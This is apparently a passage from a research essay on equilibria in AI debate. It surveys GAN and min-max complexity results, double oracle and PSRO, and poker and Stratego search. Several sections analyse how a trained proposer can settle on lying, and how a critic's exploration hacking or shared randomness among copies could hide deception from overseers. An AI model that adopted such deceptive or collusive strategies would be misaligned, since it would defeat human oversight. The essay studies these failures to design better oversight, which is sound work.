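Randomising over networks takes extra resources, so it matters whether an equilibrium exists without it. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) prove in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that several standard kinds of GAN have no equilibrium in single networks when the generator is too limited to match the data.

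Suppose the data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generator can produce only bell curves with a standard deviation of at most 1. Its closest match is a curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator gives each sample a score that can't change too steeply, and it is trained to score real samples higher than generated ones. Real samples tend to lie further from 0, so its best reply is to score each sample by its distance from 0. The generator can then raise its average score from 0.80 to 1.17 by moving the centre of its curve from 0 to 1. The discriminator responds by lowering its scores on that side, which gives the generator a reason to move again.

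Randomising helps because two generators centred on opposite sides of 0 would together produce a wider distribution than either could alone. But an equilibrium can sometimes exist despite the limitation. If the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, the discriminator rewards samples close to 0, and the best generator is already as close as it can get.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested trained networks. They trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces, for 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator for up to 10,000 more updates. In all six cases, the generator quickly improved its score against the frozen discriminator while its images got much worse. The original pairs of networks were therefore not at a Nash equilibrium, even though they produced good images.

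This experiment resembles the frozen-opponent test that Buhl and colleagues propose for debate, and it shows that good behaviour can depend on an opponent that keeps adapting. A debater that seems honest during training might likewise stop being honest if developers froze the critic and kept rewarding the debater. These larger GANs may still have an equilibrium that training failed to find.

Farnia and Ozdaglar define a substitute, the proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator may adjust after the generator moves but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustment. They prove that the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN is part of such an equilibrium.

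### An equilibrium against smaller networks

Gidel and colleagues keep to one network per player and weaken the equilibrium instead. Their proof has three steps:

1. If players could use any average of the available networks, their strategy sets would be convex and an equilibrium would exist.
2. A short list of networks for each player comes close to that equilibrium.
3. One larger network can imitate a short list of smaller ones, by using its random input to decide which of them to run.

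The result is a pair of networks with p parameters each, and neither loses more than about ε to any sufficiently small opponent. The opponent's permitted size grows roughly as ε√p. If p is a billion and ε is 0.05, the limit is about 1,600 parameters, ignoring a constant and a logarithm. The pair is therefore in equilibrium only against tiny networks, and another network with a billion parameters might beat either of them easily.

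The theorem also makes assumptions that language models don't meet. The payoff must be linear in the distribution of play that each network produces. Debate meets this condition if we describe a debater by its distribution over complete plans. But the networks must also be of a simple type that turns one random number into a complete move, whereas a language model draws new random numbers for every token. Gidel and colleagues think they could extend the proof to other types of network, but expect that allowing more random inputs would be very challenging.

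They also ran an experiment outside these assumptions, on a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide their troops among battlefields. The networks took 16 random numbers as input and had four hidden layers of 16 units each. Over training, the amount that a best-responding opponent could win fell towards zero. With three battlefields, they could search for the best response directly, which is not possible in debate.

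### Players that forget

A game can also lack an equilibrium because a player forgets. A player has imperfect recall if it forgets something it knew earlier in the game, including its own moves. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, gives an example adapted from a 2008 game by Philipp Wichardt. A footballer taking a penalty picks left or right before the whistle, and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way.

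If she picks each side half the time at both points, her choices match half the time, so she scores at most 25% of the time against a goalkeeper who also randomises equally. Choosing left both times would score 50% of the time. But then the goalkeeper should always dive left and she should switch to right, so no pair of strategies is stable.

She could restore an equilibrium, in which she scores half the time, by tossing one coin before the game and following it both times, but she would have to remember the result. Game theorists distinguish a mixed strategy, which randomises once over complete plans, from a behaviour strategy, which randomises separately at each decision. The two are equivalent only for a player who remembers everything. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies is Σ₂ᴾ-complete when the required precision is high.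 The problem stays hard in some two-player zero-sum games where only one player forgets.

A language model whose context contains the whole transcript can see its own statements, so public moves cause no problem of this kind. It becomes a forgetful player in other situations:

- The debate is longer than the model's context, and the software drops or summarises early statements.
- The model privately picks a line of attack at random, and the software deletes its reasoning before the next turn.
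- Several copies of the model check different parts of an argument without communicating, but receive a single reward.

Forgetting matters most when the player needs to be unpredictable, because a model that follows a fixed plan can work out its earlier choices from the plan. If the model has to randomise, the developer can let it carry out a mixed strategy by saving its private notes or giving every copy the same random number. A shared random number also makes it easier for the copies to coordinate on a lie, so the developer may prefer to withhold it.

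### What gradient training looks for

Even when an equilibrium exists, gradient training makes only small changes to the weights and does not check every alternative. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, defines a corresponding local solution, the (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium, at which neither player can gain ε or more by moving its weights a distance of at most δ. Stationary points meet a still weaker condition, that neither player's gradient points towards an improvement. They always exist if the weights have fixed limits and the payoff is smooth.

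A stationary point can be far from an equilibrium. When the footballer and the goalkeeper both choose left and right with equal probability, changing either of her two probabilities alone does not change her chance of scoring, so gradient training could stop there. Raising both of her probabilities of choosing left from 0.5 to 0.6 increases her chance of scoring only from 25% to 26%, but raising both to 1 doubles it to 50%.

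Finding a stationary point can also be hard, even in a zero-sum game. With a single objective, gradient descent finds an ε-approximate one in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that with two opposed players the problem is PPAD-complete if the weights one player may use can depend on the other's. Their proof relies on this dependence, which debaters' weights don't have. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that this kind of dependence can make the problem hard even when the payoff is bilinear, a case that linear programming solves when the players' choices are independent.

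Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, removed the link and proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard. Earlier proofs for other games made one player imitate the other, which fails in a zero-sum game because the imitated player would gain by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build a circuit in which each wire carries a 1 if the two players' numbers for it are far apart, and a 0 if they are close. If a wire should carry a 1 but doesn't, the players' numbers are forced together in a way that solves a second PPAD-hard problem. Every stationary point therefore solves one of the two hard problems.

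Three later results narrow the possible ways out:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, consider algorithms that learn about the payoff only by asking for its value and gradient at chosen points, as training does. In the worst case, the number of queries is exponential in the number of weights, whether or not PPAD contains hard problems.
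- Simple payoffs don't help either. The problem is PPAD-hard for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms, as Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) show in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*. The same hardness applies to zero-sum games between two teams of two players who can't coordinate their choices within a team. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) also reports a PPAD-completeness result for team games.
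- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, give each player a single number between 0 and 1. High accuracy is still hard to reach, unless every problem in CLS, the part of PPAD that includes gradient descent, is easy. A deterministic method that only queries values and gradients needs a number of queries proportional to at least 1/√ε, so two more decimal places cost ten times as many.

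Earlier sections traced the difficulty of zero-sum debate to the size of its payoff table. These results add a second source of difficulty, because a payoff that is linear in a debater's probabilities is usually not linear in its network's weights. The results concern worst-case payoffs, so training may still converge in a real debate. A developer could then measure both networks' gradients to test whether training has reached a stationary point, which is far easier than testing for a global equilibrium.

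### One network on both sides

In self-play, both sides use the same weights, so an equilibrium must also be symmetric, meaning that neither side gains by departing from the weights they share. The game is symmetric if a model plays the proposer in half of its debates and the critic in the other half, because two versions of the model that swapped places would also swap payoffs.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, prove that symmetric min-max games always have a symmetric stationary point, where both players use the same parameters, but that finding one is PPAD-complete even for quadratic payoffs. It follows that no learning algorithm run by both sides can reach a stationary point in polynomial time in every symmetric game, unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. Two networks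 trained separately can end up different, but a stationary point where they differ may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

### When a larger network joins the game

Even if training reaches an equilibrium between networks of one size, the resulting strategies may be poor in the full game, where the opponent can be any size. In the three-by-two debate, suppose critics with a billion parameters can attack quotes but can't follow an argument well enough to attack its logic. The critic then has only one strategy, and the proposer's best response is always to slip in a logical error, which wins 90% of the time. This is an equilibrium among networks of that size, and the proposer is never honest. Freezing the proposer and training new critics of the same size would not reveal the problem.

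This proposer would score 0.2 against a larger critic that could attack logic. The critic would win 80% of the time, compared with 40% at the equilibrium of the full game, so the proposer's exploitability is 0.4. An honest proposer would still score 0.6 against the larger critic.

Gidel and colleagues defend equilibria between limited players by arguing that an ideal strategy may be too complex for any real player to use. This argument works well for games such as poker, where the goal is to do well against the opponents one actually meets. It is weaker for oversight, because an answer can be wrong even if no available critic can show it. Buhl and colleagues' safety case therefore has to specify how much computation each side may use, as well as whether the two sides are in equilibrium.

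One could test how much size matters by freezing a proposer and training larger and larger critics against it. If the critics' win rate kept rising with size, the proposer's equilibrium would hold only among networks of its own size. A win rate that levelled off would be encouraging, but it could also mean that training had missed the same attack at every size. Even strong Go programs have been open to such attacks, losing to opponents that were much weaker overall.

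## Can double oracle methods solve a game while looking at few of its strategies?

Double oracle methods can solve many games while looking at few of their strategies. A double oracle method starts with one strategy for each player and solves the game restricted to those strategies. It then adds each player's best response, solves the larger game, and repeats until neither player has a better reply. Researchers have reached strong play this way in tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games whose payoff tables are too large to write down. But some games need exponentially many rounds, and a run that stops slightly too early can end with only dishonest strategies.

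### Growing a game from best responses

In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced the method for a robot that must cross a building where an adversary has hidden sensors. The robot has far too many possible paths to list. But if it knows how likely each sensor placement is, a standard shortest-path algorithm quickly finds its best path. The double oracle algorithm uses such best-response subroutines for both players:

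1. Give each player a pool containing one arbitrary strategy.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which the players may use only their pools. A linear program gives each player's equilibrium mixture.
3. For each player, find the best response to the opponent's mixture among all the strategies in the full game.
4. Add the best responses to the pools and return to step 2. If both were already there, stop.

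The algorithm must stop, because every further round adds at least one strategy and there are finitely many. When it stops, each player's pool already contains that player's best response in the full game. No strategy in the pool earns more than the player's mixture, since the mixtures are an equilibrium of the restricted game. So no strategy in the full game earns more, and the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game.

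Each round also yields a bound on how far the players are from equilibrium. In a debate, let U be what the proposer's best response earns against the critic's mixture, and let L be what the proposer's mixture earns against the critic's best response. The critic's mixture limits the proposer to at most U, and the proposer's mixture guarantees it at least L, so the value of the game lies between L and U. The gap U − L is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. Step 3 already computes both numbers, so a developer can stop when the gap is small enough.

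McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on seven versions of the robot problem, with 16 to 328 sensor placements, and it stopped after 14 to 47 rounds. In one version, 30 rounds took 18 seconds, while solving the full game with a single linear program took almost two and a half hours. Many strategies, such as paths that lead the robot far out of its way, may never enter a pool. If every strategy entered, the algorithm would be slower than solving the full game directly.

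### A run on the small debate

Suppose the proposer's pool in the three-by-two debate starts with a fabricated quote and the critic's pool starts with an attack on logic. The range in the table runs from L to U.

| Round | Proposer's pool | Critic's pool | Value of restricted game | Range for true value | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fabricated quote | Logic | 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | Attack on quotes |
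| 2 | Fabricated quote | Logic, quotes | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | Logical error |
| 3 | Fabricated quote, logical error | Logic, quotes | 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.6 | Honesty |
| 4 | All three answers | Logic, quotes | 0.6 | 0.6 | Nothing |

Honesty is the proposer's only equilibrium strategy, but double oracle adds it to the pool last. In round 2 the critic attacks only quotes, so a logical error earns 0.9 and honesty only 0.6. Honesty becomes the best response when the critic balances its attacks, which it has no reason to do until the proposer's pool contains both lies.

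A developer who accepted a gap of 0.05 would stop in round 3 with a proposer that always lies. A developer who meant to continue might also stop there if the best-response search were noisy, because honesty wins 60% of debates against the round 3 critic and each lie wins 55%. This difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 780 debates with each answer.

Starting the proposer's pool with honesty helps a little. The proposer still switches to a fabricated quote in round 2, because the critic attacks only logic, but it returns to honesty as soon as the critic's pool has both attacks. However, a developer would need an honest strategy to put in the pool, and debate is supposed to produce that strategy for questions that people can't check.

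### Training the best responses

When the game is too complex for an exact best-response algorithm, a developer can train an approximate best response instead. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) presented policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which use reinforcement learning for step 3. The opponent's mixture is held fixed during training, so the learner faces a fixed environment and any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used. The new agent then plays simulated games against every agent in the opponent's pool to fill in its row or column of the payoff table. For debate, 50 versions on each side and 400 debates per pairing would come to a million debates. If each round of training took an hour, a hundred rounds would take about four days, far less than with the smooth oracle, which needed 1.1 million training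 runs one after another.

PSRO also lets the developer choose which mixture of the pool each new agent trains against, and the choice affects whether honesty ever appears.

Iterated best response trains each player only against the opponent's latest version. In the small debate, it never finds the honest strategy, because the critic always attacks one thing, the proposer answers with the lie that the attack misses, and the two repeat the same four steps forever.

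Another option is to train against every member of the pool equally often, as in fictitious play. This finds honesty a round earlier than double oracle, because after round 1 the critic's pool contains one attack of each kind. But the result depends on which critics training happens to produce. If training had produced two slightly different critics that attack quotes, the mixture would attack quotes two-thirds of the time, and a logical error would earn 0.67. The equilibrium of the restricted game doesn't have this problem, because near-copies of a strategy share the weight that one of them would have had.

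*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard PSRO uses one fixed rule, such as equal shares or a Nash equilibrium, both to train new agents and to choose the mixture it evaluates. A developer could use a different rule for each, for example by training against equal shares and deploying the equilibrium mixture.

Double oracle methods also don't need to solve the restricted game exactly in every round. Online double oracle runs Hedge on the pools while they grow, but resets all the weights to be equal whenever a new strategy arrives. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been in the pool from the start. This weight takes little computation, because a strategy's total payoff against all the opponent's past mixtures is the number of rounds times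 its payoff against their average. If two existing strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new strategy gets a weight of 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

Wang and colleagues prove that, if adding strategies doesn't disturb the weights too much, exploitability falls in proportion to √(k/T), where k is the size of the larger final pool and T is the number of rounds. But this bound counts only what a player could gain from strategies in the final pools. By that measure, the lying proposer and its critic in round 3 of the small debate are both unexploitable, because honesty isn't in the pool yet.

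### Leagues

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind used a similar method in 2019 when they trained a league of agents for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. The main agents played against each other and against saved past versions of the league's members. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the rest and didn't have to be good all-round players. A critic that knows only one very effective attack would be useful in a league like this, even if it lost most of its debates.

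*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a smaller league for poker. The agent trains against a league of fixed size, a buffer of its own past versions and a set of deliberately flawed players. At regular intervals it plays every league member. A league that keeps only its highest scorers could be risky in debate. If most proposers in the league fabricated quotes, a critic that attacked only logic would lose 90% of its debates and be removed from the league, and then nothing would deter logical errors.

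PSRO has many other variants. In their survey *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite work on air combat between drones, teams of cooperating agents, and red teaming, where one language model searches for inputs that make another misbehave.

### Games that need exponentially many rounds

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, construct small games that double oracle takes a very long time to solve. In one of them, each player names a number, and the player with the higher number wins one point, or two if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players name the largest number allowed, so each needs just one strategy. But the best response to an opponent who names M is M + 1, so the pools climb one number per round. With 30-bit numbers and random starting strategies, this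 takes hundreds of millions of rounds on average, even though a very short program can describe the rules.

Hazan and Koren's hill game, which is used to prove a limit on what any algorithm can do with a best-response oracle, also forces a player to climb step by step, but only if the oracle breaks ties unhelpfully. In Zhang and Sandholm's game, better tie-breaking can't help because the extra point makes M + 1 the unique best response. A debate would resemble this game if the judge gave its clearest verdicts to replies that went only slightly beyond the argument they answered.

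The players in that game choose their numbers without seeing each other's choices. For zero-sum games in which both players always see the full state, Zhang and Sandholm's exponential lower bounds on the number of rounds double oracle takes to reach an approximate equilibrium depend on ties being broken unfavorably. In one example, chance picks one of k topics. On one topic the players play matching pennies, and on each of the others the first player has a move that always wins. There are 2ᵏ complete plans, each with a move for every topic. If every tie is broken unfavorably, double oracle can keep adding plans for 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds while the first player could still gain 2/k by changing strategy.

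Two variants for game trees, sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle, avoid this by letting a player combine moves from different plans in its pool. In the example with 30 topics, there are about a billion plans but only 60 moves per player. Both variants finish in a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the game tree. That guarantee is of little use for debate, because the tree of possible texts is astronomically large.

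Zhang and Sandholm also consider adding a best response only if it improves a player's payoff by at least some amount α. This prevents the bad case with topics, where the second player keeps adding plans that don't improve its payoff, but it doesn't fix the other examples. In the small debate, any α above 0.05 would permanently keep honesty out of the pool.

Double oracle needs a huge pool to solve some games exactly because their equilibria use many strategies. Suppose one player picks a string of k bits and the other wins only by guessing it exactly. In the only equilibrium, both players choose among all 2ᵏ strings with equal probability, so double oracle must add every string. But Zhang and Sandholm show that double oracle reaches an ε-equilibrium of this game after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, however long the strings are. More generally, Lipton and Young proved that a fairly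 short list of strategies is nearly optimal in any zero-sum game. The number-naming game, by contrast, is hard because the one strategy that matters is hard to find.

Researchers have rarely run into such cases. Zhang and Sandholm themselves report that variants of double oracle tend to need only tens or hundreds of rounds, and they cite the board game Barrage Stratego and StarCraft as successes. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that many benchmark games need only small sets of strategies. But nobody can compute an exact best response in the largest games, so success there is measured by matches won rather than by low exploitability.

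### Language models as oracles

The oracle can have a language model write a best response instead of training one. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes Prompt-PSRO, in which each strategy is a prompt for a language model and the oracle searches for a prompt that does better against the opponent's mixture. Gemp and colleagues, who designed Prompt-PSRO, applied game solvers of this kind to scripted negotiations and debates. Other researchers have the model write programs. LLM-PSRO (2025) samples several programs and keeps the best, but its designers tested the programs only against each other.

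Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, went further by testing against outside opponents. In each of 20 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the game's rules and the code or a description of opponents in the current equilibrium mixture, and wrote a program to beat them. The best version of the method then improved the program with an evolutionary search. The final pools contained only about 20 programs.

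In matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, the resulting mixture lost by about 25 throws on average to whichever of 43 hand-written opponents did best against it, with a spread of about 20 between runs. PSRO with neural networks lost by 423. When the model saw nothing about its opponents, its programs lost by 614. Hennes and colleagues found that the equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program, and they suspect that the model wrote narrow replies when it saw only this program. Showing the model the five most heavily weighted opponents usually worked better.

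They also tested Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker, in matches of 100 hands. The opponents were a nearly optimal strategy computed with CFR+, a player that always calls, and a player that always folds. The worst loss was 4.4 points, to the CFR+ strategy, compared with 58.4 for PSRO with neural networks.

These figures can greatly understate exploitability, because the test opponents don't adapt. In the small debate, a proposer that always inserts a logical error has an exploitability of 0.4, but against the equilibrium critic it scores only 0.05 below the value of the game. An equilibrium opponent punishes some mistakes, but it doesn't change its play to exploit them fully.

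Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, do test with new opponents. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes both programs that solve problems such as planning delivery routes and programs that generate hard instances of those problems. The two sides resemble a proposer and a critic, except that a computer scores the solutions, so there is no judge to fool. Each side adds one program per round for eight rounds. Ke and colleagues estimate exploitability from how much each round's new programs gain. The estimate generally fell, with fluctuations, but they show it as a curve for one representative run and give no final figure.

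Other tests support keeping a pool. Training each side only against the other's latest program beat training on a fixed set of problems, but training against pools did better still. Pools helped most on unusual problems. In one bin-packing test where items arrive in order of size, the pool method's solutions were 12% worse than the reference, while those of the method trained on fixed problems were 40% worse.

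### What a failed search for a better reply proves

The proof that double oracle ends at an equilibrium assumes exact best responses. Training may miss a better reply, so trained replies give only a lower bound on each player's exploitability.

In round 3 of the small debate, a training run that explored only variations on the two lies would earn 0.55 and find nothing new. The measured gap would be zero, so the algorithm would stop and the developer would conclude that the game's value was 0.55. Exploration hacking could cause the same mistake on the critic's side if the critic never tried an attack that would expose a lie.

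More training can only tighten the lower bound, but sometimes a little training is enough to reveal a large gain. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters began to exploit a frozen model with 120 billion after about 50 training steps. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, notes that a fixed opponent makes the learning problem simple enough for a small network. Training an exploiter can therefore take much less compute than training the agent it tests.

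Even the lower bound holds only if the developer measures it on fresh debates. If a developer trains 20 equally good replies and tests each in 100 debates, the one that scores highest will typically appear about 9 percentage points better than it is, by chance alone.

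## Can search during play make up for an unsolved game?

A program that can't solve a whole game in advance can still search from the position it has reached. Chess programs get much of their strength this way, because both players see the whole board. In games with hidden information, search needs extra safeguards. In a debate, it also depends on a model's prediction of what the judge will accept.

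### Search when nothing is hidden

In chess, the best move depends only on the current position and what can follow from it, so a program can ignore all other positions. There are usually still too many possible continuations to search completely. In depth-limited search, the program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates the value of each position at that depth, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move.

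Suppose every estimate is within δ of the true value. Working backwards doesn't increase the error, so the program's value for each candidate move is also within δ, and the move it picks is at most 2δ worse than the best one. If the program makes five moves, it gives up at most 10δ in total, whatever the opponent does. If δ is 1 percentage point, its chance of winning falls by at most 10 points.

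### The coin-toss game

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small zero-sum game to show why this reasoning fails when information is hidden. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can either sell the coin or play it. Selling earns 50 cents if the coin landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

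If player 2 guesses heads with probability p, playing earns player 1 an average of 1 − 2p after heads and 2p − 1 after tails. When p is 1/4, these averages are 0.50 and −0.50, the same as selling earns, so player 1 averages zero whatever it does. Any other p lets player 1 average more than zero. Swapping the sale prices, so that selling earns 50 cents after tails and loses 50 cents after heads, changes player 2's best p to 3/4 without changing the guessing part of the game. Player 2's best p therefore depends on the payoffs from selling, even though player 2 guesses only when player 1 hasn't sold.

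Depth-limited search can fail here even if its estimates are perfect. Suppose player 1 looks one move ahead and uses the equilibrium values of playing, 0.50 after heads and −0.50 after tails. Playing and selling then look equally good, so the search might play after heads and sell after tails. Player 2 could then always guess heads, and player 1 would lose 0.75 on average. The value of playing depends on how often player 1 plays after heads and after tails, so one number per position isn't enough.

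### Safe subgame solving

Poker programs typically begin with a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game, which they compute from a simplified version of it. During play, they solve the subgame they have reached in finer detail. The subgame is everything that can follow the moves so far.

Unsafe subgame solving assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. In Brown and Sandholm's example blueprint, player 1 plays the coin 3/4 of the time after heads and half the time after tails. A played coin is therefore heads 60% of the time, and player 2's best reply is to always guess heads. But player 1 can exploit this by playing only after tails, which earns an average of 75 cents. Player 2's blueprint strategy, which sometimes forfeits a dollar without guessing, would have held player 1 to an average of 50 cents.

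Safe subgame solving doesn't assume that the opponent follows the blueprint. For each piece of private information the opponent might hold, it calculates the highest payoff the opponent could get against the blueprint from that point on. It then solves a modified subgame in which the opponent can leave with that payoff. If the opponent can't gain by staying, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

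In the coin game, player 1 can leave with 0 after heads or 0.50 after tails, so player 2 can guess heads between 50% and 75% of the time. One method, maxmargin, picks the strategy that makes the smallest improvement over the blueprint as large as possible. Reach subgame solving also uses the fact that a player 1 who holds heads could have sold the coin for 50 cents, so player 2 can safely let that player earn up to 50 cents by playing. This widens the range to between 25% and 75%. Because the value of the game is zero, player 1's best average payoff equals player 2's exploitability.

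| Player 2's method | Chance of guessing heads | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (tails 25%, forfeit 25%) | 0.50 |
| Unsafe | 100% | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| Reach with maxmargin | 50% | 0.25 |
| Exact equilibrium values for leaving | 25% | 0 |

The basic guarantee is modest, because a safe search that starts from a very exploitable blueprint may end with a very exploitable strategy. One way to do better, shown in the last row, is to estimate what the opponent would earn at equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm prove that if these estimates are within Δ, exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that any change to the subgames could achieve. Their theorem covers games in which players make all their moves in public. Unlike the basic guarantee, it allows the result to be worse than the blueprint.

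A good estimate of a game's value can be easier to get than a good strategy. For a shortened form of no-limit hold'em, Brown and Sandholm solved a simplified game 0.02% of the size of the original. One of the resulting strategies lost 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a perfect opponent, while perfect play would have lost 37. Yet they estimated the loss under perfect play almost exactly from the simplified game, at 35.

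Their measurements also show that unsafe solving is erratic. In one poker variant, it cut exploitability from 346 to 79 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while maxmargin cut it only to 234. In another, unsafe solving raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while maxmargin cut it to about 20. A method that combined estimates with reach solving cut it to 73 in the first variant and 10 in the second.

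### From poker to Stratego

These techniques were a key part of Libratus, which beat champion players at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it made aggressive "overbets" that top players did not use at the time. When an opponent made a bet that its blueprint did not include, Libratus solved a new subgame instead of treating the bet as the nearest one in the blueprint. DeepStack, another 2017 program that reached expert level in the same game, used a similar method. At the depth limit, its neural networks estimated the value of every possible hand, given how likely each player was to hold each hand. ReBeL (2020) learned such estimates through self-play, and Student of Games (2023) applied one algorithm both to poker and to games without hidden information, such as chess and Go.

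These programs have to consider every situation either player might think possible, including what each thinks the other thinks. In two-player hold'em, that means about 1.6 million combinations of hands. In Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to, it can mean 10¹⁸ positions.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) avoids listing them all. Its program, Obscuro, keeps the positions that fit its own observations, usually at most a million, and samples a few hundred of them. It discards a position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled the position out. It then solves the remaining subgame with a variant of CFR+ while extending the tree, and Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess, evaluates the positions at the edge of the tree.

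Obscuro ran on consumer hardware and won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human. It scored 85% over 1,000 games against the previous best program. Replacing Stockfish's estimates with a crude count of pieces and visible squares made it much weaker, although it still narrowly beat the previous program. With 1/8 of a second to think, it scored 56% against a version with 1/16, but with 16 seconds it scored only 52% against a version with 8.

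Zhang and Sandholm judge Obscuro by its match results. Their way of discarding positions has no safety guarantee. They say exploitability is hard to compare because Obscuro never has a strategy for the whole game, only for the part it is searching.

Stratego hides far more information, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible configurations. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that combines self-play with search. One network learns to choose moves and predict results. A second learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces by training on self-play games, where those pieces are known. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays each candidate move forward 40 moves with its own network on both sides, and averages the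 predicted results.

Training Ataraxos took 16 high-end graphics processors for a week and four more for four days, and cost less than $8,000. Ataraxos then won 15 games, drew four and lost one against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. This is a better test than a few surprise games, but only one person searched for a best response, and we can learn little from the result about what a trained opponent could find.

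Search added about 120 points to Ataraxos's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, but only because a penalty kept it close to the trained network's own choices. The search estimates each move's value on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. With the usual settings, if one move's estimated value is 0.05 higher than another's, the search multiplies its relative probability by about 10. Without the penalty, the factor is about 70 billion, so the search nearly always plays the move with the highest estimated value. That version rated about 360 points below the network with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that it exploited quirks of the network that other opponents didn't share.

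Training alone can also produce strong play. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The two techniques they highlight, averaging the network's weights and learning only from the most informative moves, are both part of training.

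### Searching for an equilibrium among answers

Researchers have also used equilibrium search to choose what a language model says. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a model may give an answer to a question but reject the same answer when asked to check it. In the game, a generator receives a random instruction to be correct or incorrect and picks one of a few candidate answers. A discriminator sees the answer but not the instruction, and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both earn a point if the guess is right.

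The generator and discriminator share a payoff, so they can win by agreeing on a false answer. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator could offer "Nairobi" as the correct answer and "Honolulu" as the incorrect one. If the discriminator labels them the same way, both players win every time. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise both players for moving away from the model's original probabilities. A no-regret method then brings average play to a coarse correlated equilibrium of the penalised game. Running 5,000 rounds with four candidate answers takes about a fifth of a second.

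On a set of difficult school science questions, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 47% to 58%, more than a 65-billion-parameter model scored without it. But on 200 questions about helpful, honest and harmless answers, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 61% with the default settings, compared with 69% when the discriminator ranked the answers alone. The method reconciles a model's answers to two ways of asking a question, so it can't correct an error that appears in both.

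Later work changes the players. *Truth or Deceit?* (2024) formally defines a similar game between a generator and a verifier. In *Decoding Game* (2024), a strategist chooses how to pick words, and an opponent called Nature tries to make the strategist's text score badly by choosing the true distribution of language from those close to the model's.

Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Nash Equilibrium Text*, treat each position in a text as a player that chooses a token and earns more the likelier that token is, given all the others. Any change that helps one player makes the whole text more probable, so revision can't return to an earlier version. For example, the method revises "The city of Barcelona is the capital of Spain" by changing "Barcelona" to "Madrid". Jafari and colleagues caution that a more probable text need not be more accurate. On three question-answering benchmarks,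 their method matched reference answers better than ordinary models up to 18 times larger, though every model received the length of the reference answer. No player in this game gains by misleading a judge, so it doesn't test the problem debate has to solve.

### What a debater could search

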